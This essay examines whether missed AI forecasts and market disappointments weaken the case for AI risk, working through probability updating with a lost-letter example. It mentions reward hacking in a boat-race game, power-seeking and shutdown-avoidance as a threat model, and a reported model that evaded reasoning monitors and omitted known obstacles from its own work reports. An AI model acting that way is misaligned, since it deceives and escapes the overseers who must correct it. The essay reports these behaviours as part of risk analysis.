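# Does the case for AI risk weaken when AI is hyped and then fails to deliver?

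## The case for AI risk and the promises attached to it

The case for AI risk, or risk case for short, is the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could become capable enough to cause a catastrophe and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. The argument predates the current AI boom. The Brookings Institution's *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) traces it to 1965, when I. J. Good described how a machine smarter than its makers might design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind.

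Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, warnings about AI risk have come alongside claims that very powerful AI will arrive soon, often by a named year or in a named product. Both company heads and independent forecasters make these claims. Some become missed promises, meaning that a result promised for a certain date or product did not appear as stated. After each one, people ask whether the warnings are less credible too. The answer depends on how much the warnings rely on the predicted dates.

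### The premises, and the date as an extra

The risk case comes apart into four premises:

1. Powerful AI is possible.
2. People will build it, because it would be enormously valuable.
3. Nobody yet knows how to control it reliably.
4. Loss of control, or deliberate misuse, could be catastrophic.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, is the most careful long statement of the loss-of-control branch of the case for AI risk. To support the claim that advanced AI is possible, Carlsmith points out that the brain has to fit in a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and has cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computers face none of these limits. He is more guarded about the incentives to build AI that plans ahead. Planning is useful for many tasks, so developers have reason to build systems that do it, but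 translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to need it, and an automated economy might rely largely on narrower tools.

The premise about control rests on how modern AI systems are trained. Developers reward behaviour and hope that the right aims result, rather than writing the aims in line by line. Brookings gives the example of a computer boat race in which developers rewarded the program for points, expecting it to win, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points without finishing. That is harmless in a game, but the worry is about a system that plans, understands its situation and has an aim slightly different from the one its makers wanted. Nearly any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so such a system would have a reason to gain power over people whatever its aim. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where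 contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist removal.

The argument for risk from misuse is shorter. In this case, a user wants to cause harm and the system does what the user wants. The argument also assumes that powerful AI is possible and that someone will build it, but the rest depends on who gets access to it.

None of the four premises contains a year. Carlsmith sets a deadline of 2070, but he explains that he chose it to remind readers that they or their children may live to see the answer, and that the main arguments don't depend on the systems arriving in any particular period. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also lists timing among the preconditions, separately from the claims about power-seeking.

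Carlsmith splits the argument into six steps, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplies their probabilities to get the chance of the whole. A missed date would bear on the step that the relevant systems become possible and affordable by 2070, to which he gave 65%. He put about 5% on the whole chain ending in catastrophe by then. (In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, and he calls these estimates highly unstable.) Dividing 5 by 65 gives roughly 8% for the other five steps together, which is the conditional risk, or the probability of catastrophe given that powerful AI arrives. If a great disappointment persuaded a reader to cut the 65% to 55%, the total would fall from 5% to about 4.2%, provided the probabilities of the other steps stayed the same. They might change, since a later arrival could make the control problem easier or harder, but that would need a separate argument.

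"It will come soon" is therefore a further claim, and advocates of the risk case differ widely in how much they rely on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* put it at the centre, and readers took from it that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, was a few years off. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims only that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, which is enough to matter when the stakes are so high. *Enough about AI timelines*, a 2025 essay sympathetic to the PauseAI campaign, argues that if the proposed remedy is strong, most revisions to the expected date do not change what to do. A missed date therefore seriously weakens the first essay's argument but barely affects the last.

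### Piper's argument

Kelsey Piper, then a senior writer at the news site Vox, took up this question in an August 2024 newsletter. Model releases were running late, commercial uses were slow to appear, and commentators had begun to ask whether AI was a bust. Piper thought many of them misjudged how long inventions take to reach the market. But she granted a sober version of their case, in which the next very expensive models might fail to solve the problems that would justify the cost of training them, and a quieter period would follow.

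She answered that, in principle, this would not count against AI safety. She had been making the case since long before ChatGPT, and it rested on claims close to the four above: machines that reason as well as people and much faster seem possible, they would be worth a fortune, and nobody knows how to supervise them when they act on their own. A delay to one company's model matters a great deal to its investors, but citizens and policymakers are asking where the technology is heading, and thousands of people are working on it from many angles. Even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models (the text-predicting neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals), tended to tell her that superintelligence was possible by some other route. So if a company announces a powerful and dangerous system and fails to build it, she thinks the right response is relief at having a bit more time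 to work out a policy.

She did not expect the public to respond like that. Many people, she wrote, take "AI safety" to be the claim that superintelligence will arrive in the next few years. If it didn't arrive, she expected to hear a lot of "it turns out we didn't need AI safety". After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some officials said much the same thing. Piper had held to her own view in a December 2024 follow-up, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, subtitled "Maybe — but it matters much less than you think."

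Piper's explanation of why some oversight is warranted *now* depends more on timing than the rest of the newsletter does. She relies on the four premises but also says that the next generation of language models will probably not be dangerous, though the chance that it will be is too large to dismiss. A run of disappointing models would weaken this claim about the near future.

### The case against her

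The best reply is that governments have limited money and attention, and researchers have limited working years, so nobody prepares for every possible danger at once. AI catastrophe took priority over most other dangers because people claimed it was close. Without that claim, the danger may be just as real, but it again becomes a lower priority than harms that are already happening.

Brookings argues almost exactly this, while accepting much of the case for risk. It calls alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers want) a major unsolved problem, and says that building generally intelligent systems before there is progress on it would be extremely risky. But it judges such systems to be remote, concludes that there is "still plenty of time", and asks policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent matters. It cites a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng,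 that worrying about existential risk from AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The reasoning from remoteness to low priority doesn't go out of date in the way the judgement of remoteness does, since that judgement rested on the AI agents of mid-2025 and anyone using the argument today has to make it afresh.

Another complaint is about how the case reached the public. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent artificial general intelligence is skewing debates about AI's effects on society, and that the firms building the largest models constantly repeat it. Anyone who came to believe in the danger because those firms sounded so sure of the date has good reason to reconsider both the danger and the date. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* asks for something similar from effective altruists, many of whom are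 concerned about AI. It says believers should return to the fundamentals after each postponement, though they may end up with the same view. That seems fair, because advocates who used nearness to win attention and funding cannot credibly say afterwards that it never mattered.

Piper and Brookings mostly address different questions. Piper argues that a failed promise doesn't show that the danger is unreal, while Brookings argues that a distant danger shouldn't come first. A person could agree with both. They disagree about what to do with the extra years if the danger is further off. If good precautions take a few months to prepare, a government can wait until powerful AI is plainly near. If they take ten or twenty years, learning that the danger is fifteen years off rather than three is no reason to wait.

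### How "long" became short

People in the field used to have that same argument with different numbers. They use "timeline" to mean someone's view of when a given level of AI will arrive. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, described in April 2025 how the meaning of "long" timelines had shifted. Her essay, published on her site *Rising Tide*, was titled "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short".

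Before ChatGPT, as Toner tells it, people with "short timelines" thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as ten or twenty years. They wanted to start preparing at once because safety research, international agreement and better security at the leading companies could take decades. People with "long timelines" answered that there was no evidence such AI would arrive in the next thirty years or so, and that the effort should go to addressing bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner thinks the disagreement was perfectly sensible, whoever was right.

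An estimate of twenty years to advanced AI, which was bold in 2016, now counts as cautious. That year Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and Toner notes that a 2016 post took 8,500 words to defend such a figure. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by Forethought, gives the range of recent opinion. At the short end, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ord's example of a *long* timeline is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

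Someone who expected powerful AI in 2027, doesn't see it and moves their forecast to 2040 has made a large correction. But 2040 is still well within the range that people once gave as a reason to start work immediately. One failed forecast is not enough evidence to return to the old long view that there is nothing to prepare for in the next thirty years. Toner's own position has hardly changed, even as the meaning of "short timelines" has shifted. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, she said that she had counted as a short-timelines person when she began and doesn't really think of herself as one now. She still considers advanced AI likely enough to deserve a lot of preparation.

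Toner's history may describe a fairly small circle, though. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that long timelines had shortened only among people she knows in technology. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon do their jobs, and they laughed and said not in their lifetimes. Neither that anecdote nor agreement among insiders settles much. A commenter on Toner's site thought the burden of proof still lay with those who expect fast progress.

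### What the words mean, and what a missed date does to a belief

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Carlsmith lists several technical senses of the term, then adds that sometimes it just means "the big AI thing". Toner avoids the term because people use it so loosely. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines transformative AI by its effects instead of its abilities, roughly as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Two people can therefore give different years without disagreeing, if one means AGI and the other means its consequences.

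A timeline should also be a probability distribution over many years, not a single date. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of short timelines. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, the year by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived, and he gives a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050. He therefore thinks 2028 will probably pass without such a system. Ord says most listeners instead hear a named year as the moment when they may start complaining.

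A simple example shows how much a belief should change when an expected event doesn't happen. A woman has ordered a book and thinks it 80% likely that the shop has posted it. This is her prior, the probability she starts with. The shop uses an express service that delivers by Friday nine times in ten, but the book hasn't arrived by the end of Friday. Out of 100 such orders, the shop posts 80, of which 8 arrive late, and forgets the other 20. So 28 books don't arrive by Friday, and only 8 of them are on their way. Her new probability that the shop posted the book, the posterior, is 8 in 28, or about 29%.

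If the shop uses ordinary post instead, only one book in four arrives by Friday, so 60 of the 80 posted books would still be travelling. Adding the 20 forgotten orders gives 80 empty letterboxes, with a book on the way to 60 of them. The customer's posterior is therefore 75%, barely below where she began. An empty letterbox tells her less than it did with express post because it is now likely even if the shop posted the book. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of an empty letterbox if the shop posted the book, divided by the probability if it did not, which is 0.1 for express and 0.75 for ordinary post. Someone who was nearly certain of AGI by a given year has, like the express customer, strong evidence against that forecast when the year ends without it. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance within twenty years has learned very little after three years without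 it.

Anyone judging a missed promise therefore has to find out exactly what was promised, and whether the technology failed, a product failed or only the date was wrong. They then have to decide how much the miss should lower their estimate of the chance that dangerous AI ever arrives, and how much it should lower their estimate for the next few years. If one technical approach has stalled, they also need to consider how likely the others are to lead to dangerous AI. Another question is whether a later arrival would be safer or would come when the world is less prepared. A bad miss may also be a reason to discount the forecasters' other claims. Finally, someone has to decide which precautions to keep funding, given how long each takes to prepare.

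## Establishing what was promised and what failed

When people say that AI has failed to deliver, they may mean any of five things. A product may disappoint its users, share prices or investment may fall, or businesses may be slow to use the technology. A capability may not appear by its predicted date, or a process that forecasters relied on, such as AI speeding up AI research, may not happen. These failures bear on different parts of the risk case, and in a bad month for AI several often happen at once.

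### A disappointing product

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, advertised "a new standard for professional work". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) listed more specific promises, including financial models, scientific work and documents that "read less like AI". The benchmark scores were impressive, but early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing answers and tasks that the model ended too soon, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, and admitted that the experience could be better.

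OpenAI's risk ratings for the same model went up in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that this is also the first model it has released externally to reach High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help develop better AI. In some tests, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its own work. But its scores on the High-level biology tests slipped slightly, and most alignment results were similar.

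These are a company's assessments of its own model, and a High rating doesn't mean that the model could cause a catastrophe. But they show that a model can annoy its customers while becoming more capable in the areas that worry safety researchers. Poor sales make the next model harder to fund, so a product failure mainly weakens the second premise, that people will build powerful AI because it is valuable. A product failure is only weak evidence about whether powerful AI is possible.

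Sometimes a missing product supports the case for AI risk. OpenAI held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because, it told Bloomberg, the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Customers didn't get the model they were promised because of a failure of control, which is the subject of the third premise.

### A fall in share prices or investment

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, up 17% (Lichtenberg, *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO*, 2026). On 25 November they dropped to just under $75, below their listing price of $83 (Irish Times, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026). The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by more than 4% that day. An analyst at the bank MUFG blamed higher interest rates and doubts about how companies were financing the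 AI expansion.

Other sell-offs that year had even less to do with weak technology. Shares fell in September after heads of AI companies called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). They fell again in early November after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) lists three falls that followed advances in AI. Software shares fell when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that investors thought might take sales from software firms. Shares in memory-chip makers fell when Google published a way to run models with far less memory. A cheap new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI set off a further drop in July.

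A share price depends on how profits compare with what buyers expected. If buyers expected AI revenue to double in a year and it grows by only 50%, the shares can fall even though the technology and the business have both improved. Companies may also earn little from useful models if competition drives prices down. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about half its market value in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

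In *Bubble Politics*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht gives another reason why prices follow the technology so loosely. Investors can't buy AI "being a big deal", only things roughly linked to it, such as chips, data centres and software firms, and some of these bets exclude each other. If a few countries end up running AI for the whole world, the national data centres that other governments want will lose much of their purpose. If model developers keep most of the revenue, the firms that build products on their models will suffer. AI could therefore transform the economy and still ruin many of the people who bet on it. Leicht thinks markets overreacted to DeepSeek's R1, a cheap Chinese model released in early 2025, and underreacted to OpenAI's o-series, which showed that models improve when they use more computing on each answer.

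A crash could still slow AI down, because companies would have less money for chips and start-ups would struggle to raise any. Leicht expects the effect on the leading developers to be small, since investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing. He offers no financial analysis for this, and events in late 2026 have cast doubt on it. Investing News Network concluded that, by the end of the year, the question was whether companies could afford the borrowing, construction and power needed to meet demand. A lasting fall in investment would therefore bear on the second premise, or at least on the pace of AI development. We can learn very little about any of the four premises from a fall in share prices alone.

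Leicht's main worry is that policymakers won't separate the two. Specialists in advanced AI gained officials' attention by correctly saying that it was moving faster than officials expected, and they often cited investment figures as evidence. If investment collapses, officials will have a reason to doubt everything else the specialists told them. He thinks safety policy is especially vulnerable because concern about catastrophe often depends on believing in very fast progress and because neither American party has made the issue its own. He advises specialists to say little during a crash, since "I only predicted the technical trend" will sound like an excuse. That may protect their reputations, but it doesn't help officials decide whether the danger has changed.

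The separation also constrains people who warn about AI. Soaring valuations were weak evidence that powerful AI was close, and anyone who treated them as a sign of it can't call them irrelevant once they fall.

### Slow adoption

In late 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* gathered signs that businesses were getting little from AI. The software company Atlassian had found that 96% of companies saw no significant productivity gains, and MIT researchers had found that 95% got no return from their pilot projects. US Census data suggested that AI use by firms with more than 250 employees might have peaked. The Yale Budget Lab found no discernible labour market disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release. These figures are now dated, and a year later Investing News Network considered it settled that demand for AI was real.

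Low adoption is some evidence about capability, because a system that could do a whole job cheaply would find buyers. But firms also hold back because of legal worries, old software, habit and the trouble of reorganising work, none of which limits what the AI can do. Like poor sales, slow adoption weakens the commercial incentive in the second premise. It has less effect on the danger itself, although a society that relies less on AI may have less to lose. Someone with access to a model can try to misuse it even if few businesses have adopted it. Leicht also points out that some of the most serious risks come from systems that the leading companies run internally, which sales and adoption figures don't cover.

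### A late capability or a mechanism that doesn't work

The failure that bears most directly on timing is a capability that doesn't appear when someone said it would. In February 2025, for example, Dario Amodei wrote that AI systems would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030", a forecast Toby Ord quotes in his essay for Forethought. As of December 2026, it is too early to say Amodei was wrong. If 2027 ends without such systems, he will have missed a date he called possible. The end of 2030 would be a much more serious test, because he said "almost certainly".

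A missed deadline like this counts against the claim that powerful AI was possible *by that date*. It bears only indirectly on the first premise, which doesn't include a date. It also provides little evidence about whether anyone could control such a system.

A forecast usually also explains how the capability will come about, and this explanation can prove wrong before the forecast date arrives. Many expectations of fast progress assume a funding loop, in which better models bring in revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips make better models. The loop was under strain in late 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. One company missing its target is much less serious than the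 loop breaking down. If the loop did break, people would have less reason and less money to build powerful AI, and forecasts that assumed ever-larger models would lose their basis.

The danger depends more on another mechanism in the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. If AI could do most of that research and progress still did not accelerate, people would have more time between the first alarming systems and ones far beyond human ability. That would help people control AI and make a sudden loss of control less likely. GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating suggests that AI now has some of the necessary ability, but it does not show whether acceleration will follow.

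One failure can also look like several. The Journal's sources said the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 was a large part of the reason for OpenAI's slow sales. News of those sales then helped push technology shares down on 4 December, according to RTTNews's *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026). The product, the revenue and the share prices are therefore largely evidence of one disappointment rather than three. Shares also fell that day because of poor employment figures and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*.

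### Why a year is a poor summary of a forecast

Even when the promise concerned a capability, people often get it wrong because they remember one year from a forecast that covered decades. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts is easy to misread in this way. The most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. Ord reports that the forecast's 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

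The most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast is one by which such a system probably won't have arrived. No single year has much of the probability, just as seven is the most likely total with two dice but comes up only one time in six. The later years together have far more of the probability than the most likely year. The distribution is also lopsided, because the most likely year is already close. AI can't arrive much sooner than that, but it could arrive decades later. If 2028 passes without such a system, that will be the outcome he thought more likely, even if a newspaper calls it a failed prophecy.

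Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the present term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. He imagines a policymaker who understands this and says that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that undersells the forecast but summarizes it much better than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

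Two people can seem to disagree when they are summarizing the same forecast differently. One says that the world could change completely within a few years, and the other says that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Both statements are true on Ord's distribution, which has a median of 2038 for transformative AI.

He warns that the public treats a named year as a deadline and, if it passes quietly, may write off both the people who mentioned it and their wider community. He expects some of this in 2027. Many news outlets presented *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, although it was meant to illustrate how things might go if AI came early. By the time it was written, 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median estimate. Still, the title names a year, and readers who took that year as a forecast weren't being careless.

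### How much a miss should count

A missed forecast is evidence against the forecaster's model of how AI develops and how fast. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence, as it did in the example of the late book. Here it is the probability of the miss if the forecaster's model is right, divided by the probability of the miss if a rival model is right. Multiplying the odds on the forecaster's model before the miss by this ratio gives the odds after it.

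If the rival is a sceptic who was certain that no such AI would arrive before 2050, the sceptic gave the miss a probability of 1, so the ratio is the probability that the forecaster gave to a miss. The ratio is 0.73 for a forecaster who gave a 27% chance of arrival by the date, and 0.05 for one who gave 95%, which is a reasonable reading of "almost certainly".

Suppose a reader thought the forecaster and the sceptic equally likely to be right, so the odds were 1 to 1. After the modest forecaster's miss, the odds would be 0.73 to 1, and the reader's confidence in the forecaster's model would fall from 50% to about 42%. After the confident forecaster's miss, the odds would be 0.05 to 1, and confidence would fall to about 5%. A reader who began with 80% confidence in the forecaster would end at 74% in the modest case and 17% in the confident one. It would take nine or ten separate misses at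 27% to lower confidence as much as a single miss at 95%.

The result also depends on how likely the sceptic thought a miss was. Few sceptics are certain, so suppose this one allowed a 20% chance of arrival by the date. The modest forecaster's ratio becomes 0.73 divided by 0.80, or about 0.91, and the reader who began at 50% ends at 48%. The miss barely favours the sceptic, because both forecasters expected it. The reader's credence in the confident forecaster's view still drops to 6%.

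Forecasters sometimes explain a missed forecast by saying that something interfered. If governments or companies deliberately held AI back, a miss is weaker evidence of how fast the technology could have moved, because both models would then predict a miss. OpenAI did briefly pause training of its most capable systems in 2026, but a short pause at one company can't explain a miss of several years. The explanation is also convincing only if the forecaster stated beforehand that the date assumed no deliberate slowdown.

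### Whether a broad forecast can be wrong

A sceptic might object that the modest forecaster is judged too leniently. If someone's 80% interval runs from next year to beyond 2050, hardly anything that happens in the next two decades could prove them wrong.

The complaint is largely fair for the next few years. Kokotajlo gives a low probability to arrival in 2028, so if it doesn't happen that year, he should lose little credibility and his forecast should earn little credit. Over a longer period, though, the evidence adds up. The table compares his figures by presidential term, and his roughly 10% chance of arrival after 2050, with the same certain sceptic's forecast. The reader again starts by giving each view a 50% chance of being right.

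| If no such AI has arrived by | Chance Kokotajlo gave to this | Reader's probability for his model |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 42% |
| January 2033 | 37% | 27% |
| January 2037 | 24% | 19% |
| the end of 2050 | about 10% | 9% |

By the mid-2030s, a reader who started undecided should think the sceptic is probably wrong, although no single date refutes him. Each row of the table already includes the effect of the earlier dates, so multiplying the rows together would count the same evidence more than once. If the sceptic's view were less extreme, the reader's confidence in it would fall more slowly.

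A forecaster who spreads the probability widely to avoid embarrassment also gets less credit if the event does happen. If such AI arrived by the end of 2028, the person who said 95% would have given that outcome about three and a half times the probability that Kokotajlo did, and would deserve proportionally more credit. Readers can also check forecasters who publish many probabilities, because about 27 in every 100 events to which they give a 27% chance should happen. And people can test the mechanisms long before the final date.

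A forecast can't fail if its author keeps changing it without admitting it. But moving the date isn't always evasion. If January 2029 comes with no such AI and Kokotajlo changes nothing else in his model, his median still moves from 2030 to early 2033, because the earlier years are ruled out. A reader should score the old forecast as well as the new one. A few years ago, his median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. If 2027 ends without it, that forecast gave the outcome about a 50% chance, while a sceptic certain that such AI wouldn't arrive by then gave it 100%. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should lower the forecast's probability from 50% to about 33%, whatever Kokotajlo has written since.

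## Updating the chance that dangerous AI will arrive

A missed forecast lowers confidence in the forecaster, but it should also change what people expect of AI. The relevant probabilities are the long-run chance that powerful AI arrives within the span considered, such as this century, and the short-run chance that it arrives in the next interval, such as the next year or five years. Multiplying either one by the conditional risk gives the chance of a catastrophe from powerful AI arriving in that period, though the conditional risk may depend on when it arrives.

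When powerful AI fails to arrive by a predicted date, the chance that it will ever arrive always goes down, except for someone who was certain to begin with. But the chance that it will arrive in the next year can reasonably go up, even though most people would expect both to fall.

### The letter in the desk

A problem about a lost letter shows how this can happen. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine searching a desk for a letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing. How likely is it, after each empty drawer, that the letter is in the desk at all, and that it is in the next drawer?

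Call the starting probability L0, the number of drawers n and the number of empty drawers so far i. The searcher could have found i empty drawers in two ways:

- The letter is in the desk, but in one of the n − i drawers still closed. The probability of this is L0 × (n − i)/n.
- The letter is somewhere else. The probability of this is 1 − L0.

Added together, these come to (n − i·L0)/n. The long-run chance is the first probability as a share of that total:

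long-run chance = L0(n − i) / (n − i·L0)

The n − i closed drawers share this chance equally, so the chance for the next drawer is the same expression divided by n − i:

short-run chance = L0 / (n − i·L0)

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is somewhere in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Falk and colleagues also explained the answer without algebra, using a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and a letter that is certainly in one of the ten. The chance that the letter is in one of the eight unlocked drawers is 80%, as before. After four empty drawers, six remain, four of them unlocked. The chance that the letter is within reach is now 4 in 6, and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1 in 6. Each empty drawer makes the two locked ones a larger share of those left, which lowers the long-run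 chance of finding the letter. It also leaves fewer drawers that could hold the letter, which raises the chance for each one.

### How people answer

Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem, and a matching one about waiting for a late-night bus, to 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 students in their last year of high school. Each student answered one long-run and one short-run question. Some versions asked for numbers, and others asked only whether the probability had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Thirty-five students answered that the long-run chance fell and 27 that the short-run chance rose, but only 12 got both directions right. Nobody who had to give numbers got them right.

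About two-thirds of the answers came from keeping one of the probabilities fixed. Some students kept the long-run chance at 80% however many drawers were empty. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" one of them wrote. On that reasoning, the letter would have an 80% chance of being in the last drawer, when the right figure is 33%. Other students kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points from the long-run chance for every empty drawer. After four empty drawers, their answer would be 40%, when the right figure is 67%.

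The students had all taken some statistics. Falk and colleagues suspect that they had learned too well that past coin flips don't affect later ones, and so refused to learn anything from a run of failures. The version with locked drawers helped, and 18 of the 54 people in a second group solved it. But none of them could then solve the bus problem, which has the same structure.

People make similar mistakes about AI. An enthusiast makes one by keeping the long-run chance of AGI the same after every missed date. A critic may make the opposite mistake by cutting that chance sharply after each missed date without checking how much probability the forecast had put on that date.

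### From the desk to AI

The essayist Gwern Branwen, who transcribed the chapter and put it online, applied the same arithmetic to AI, with years in place of drawers. Suppose someone in 2000 thought AI was 90% likely to arrive by 2100, with each year equally likely. If AI hasn't arrived by 2011, the chance that it arrives by 2100 falls only to 89%. If it still hasn't arrived, the chance is about 82% in 2050 and doesn't fall below half until roughly the last decade, reaching 47% in 2090. The chance that it arrives in the following year rises from 0.9% at the start to 1.6% in 2050 and 4.7% in 2090.

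Gwern thought this answered a common jibe at technological forecasters, that they keep making predictions even though their predictions keep failing. Someone who expects a technology to arrive at an unknown time within a century should become only slightly less confident if it hasn't arrived in the first few decades. The example doesn't defend anyone who confidently named a particular year, because the probability declines slowly only because it was spread evenly over the century.

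Falk and colleagues describe police searching a neighbourhood, house by house, for an escaped prisoner after a tip from a usually reliable source. With each empty house, the officers should think it less likely that he is in the neighbourhood at all, but they should also be more alert at the next door. They would be wrong to relax just because the tip now looks doubtful.

The exception is someone who starts out certain. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Falk and colleagues discuss, Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. As others smash the busts and find nothing, he becomes more confident that each remaining bust contains it. Similarly, if someone were certain that AGI would arrive by 2050, a failure before then couldn't make them doubt that it would. This is a good reason to assign some probability to AGI never arriving.

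### When both chances fall

In the desk example, the short-run chance rises because the drawers are equally likely. Many people with short timelines don't spread their probability evenly. Suppose someone gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving in the next five years, a 30% chance of arriving in the 25 years after that, and a 20% chance of never arriving. If it doesn't arrive in the first five years, the long-run chance falls from 80% to 60%, because later arrival accounts for 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points. If the risk of catastrophe given powerful AI stayed at the roughly 8% that Carlsmith's figures imply, the overall chance of catastrophe would fall from 6.4% to 4.8%.

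The short-run chance falls much further, from 50% to 12% for the next five years. Spread evenly over 25 years, the remaining 30 points come to 6 for each five-year period, which is 12% of the 50 points left after the miss. Someone who had spread the same 80% evenly over all thirty years would have started at 13% for the first five years and would now be at 15% for the next five. So the person who expected danger sooner should now be slightly less worried about the next five years than the person who spread the chance evenly.

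Suppose a forecaster gave probability p1 to dangerous AI arriving in the first interval and p2 to it arriving in the second. If it doesn't arrive in the first, the chance for the second becomes p2/(1 − p1). The short-run chance has therefore risen if p2 is greater than p1(1 − p1). For it not to fall, a forecaster who gave 10% to the first interval must have given at least 9% to the second, and one who gave 50% to the first must have given at least 25% to the second.

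The same forecast can pass this test once and then fail it. Kokotajlo gives expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving during the present US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. The reader in this example again starts out undecided between him and the certain sceptic.

| If no such AI has arrived by | Chance in the term that follows | Chance by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
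| the time of the forecast | 14% (rest of the present term) | 45% |
| January 2029 | 20% | 36% |
| January 2033 | 9% | 20% |

In January 2029, this reader should trust Kokotajlo less than before, but should also give AI a higher chance of arriving in the coming term than they had given it for the last one. The short-run chance falls only after a second term passes without AI arriving. If the forecast is even roughly right about how the risk changes over time, a reader who relaxed in 2029 because "the AI 2027 people were wrong" would be relaxing at the worst time. But someone who thought the forecast's peak in the early 2030s was a product of hype would have no reason to keep that peak in their updated forecast.

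### Searching without ruling anything out

The long-run chance and the chance for the next attempt can also both fall when a failure doesn't rule anything out. Falk and colleagues imagine an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and may reopen them. If the letter is in the desk, each attempt has a 1 in 8 chance of finding it. After four failures, the long-run chance is 70%, and the chance for her next attempt has fallen from 10% to just under 9%. For an orderly searcher, the chances would be 67% and 17%. The professor learns less from each failure about whether the letter is in the desk, and she still has just as many drawers to choose from.

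AI research is like both searches. Researchers remember which approaches they have tried, but nobody knows how many there are to try. They can also try the right approach and wrongly reject it, for instance because the computers of the time are too slow to make it work. It therefore makes sense to consider a model with no fixed list of approaches, in which the chance of success is unknown but the same every year.

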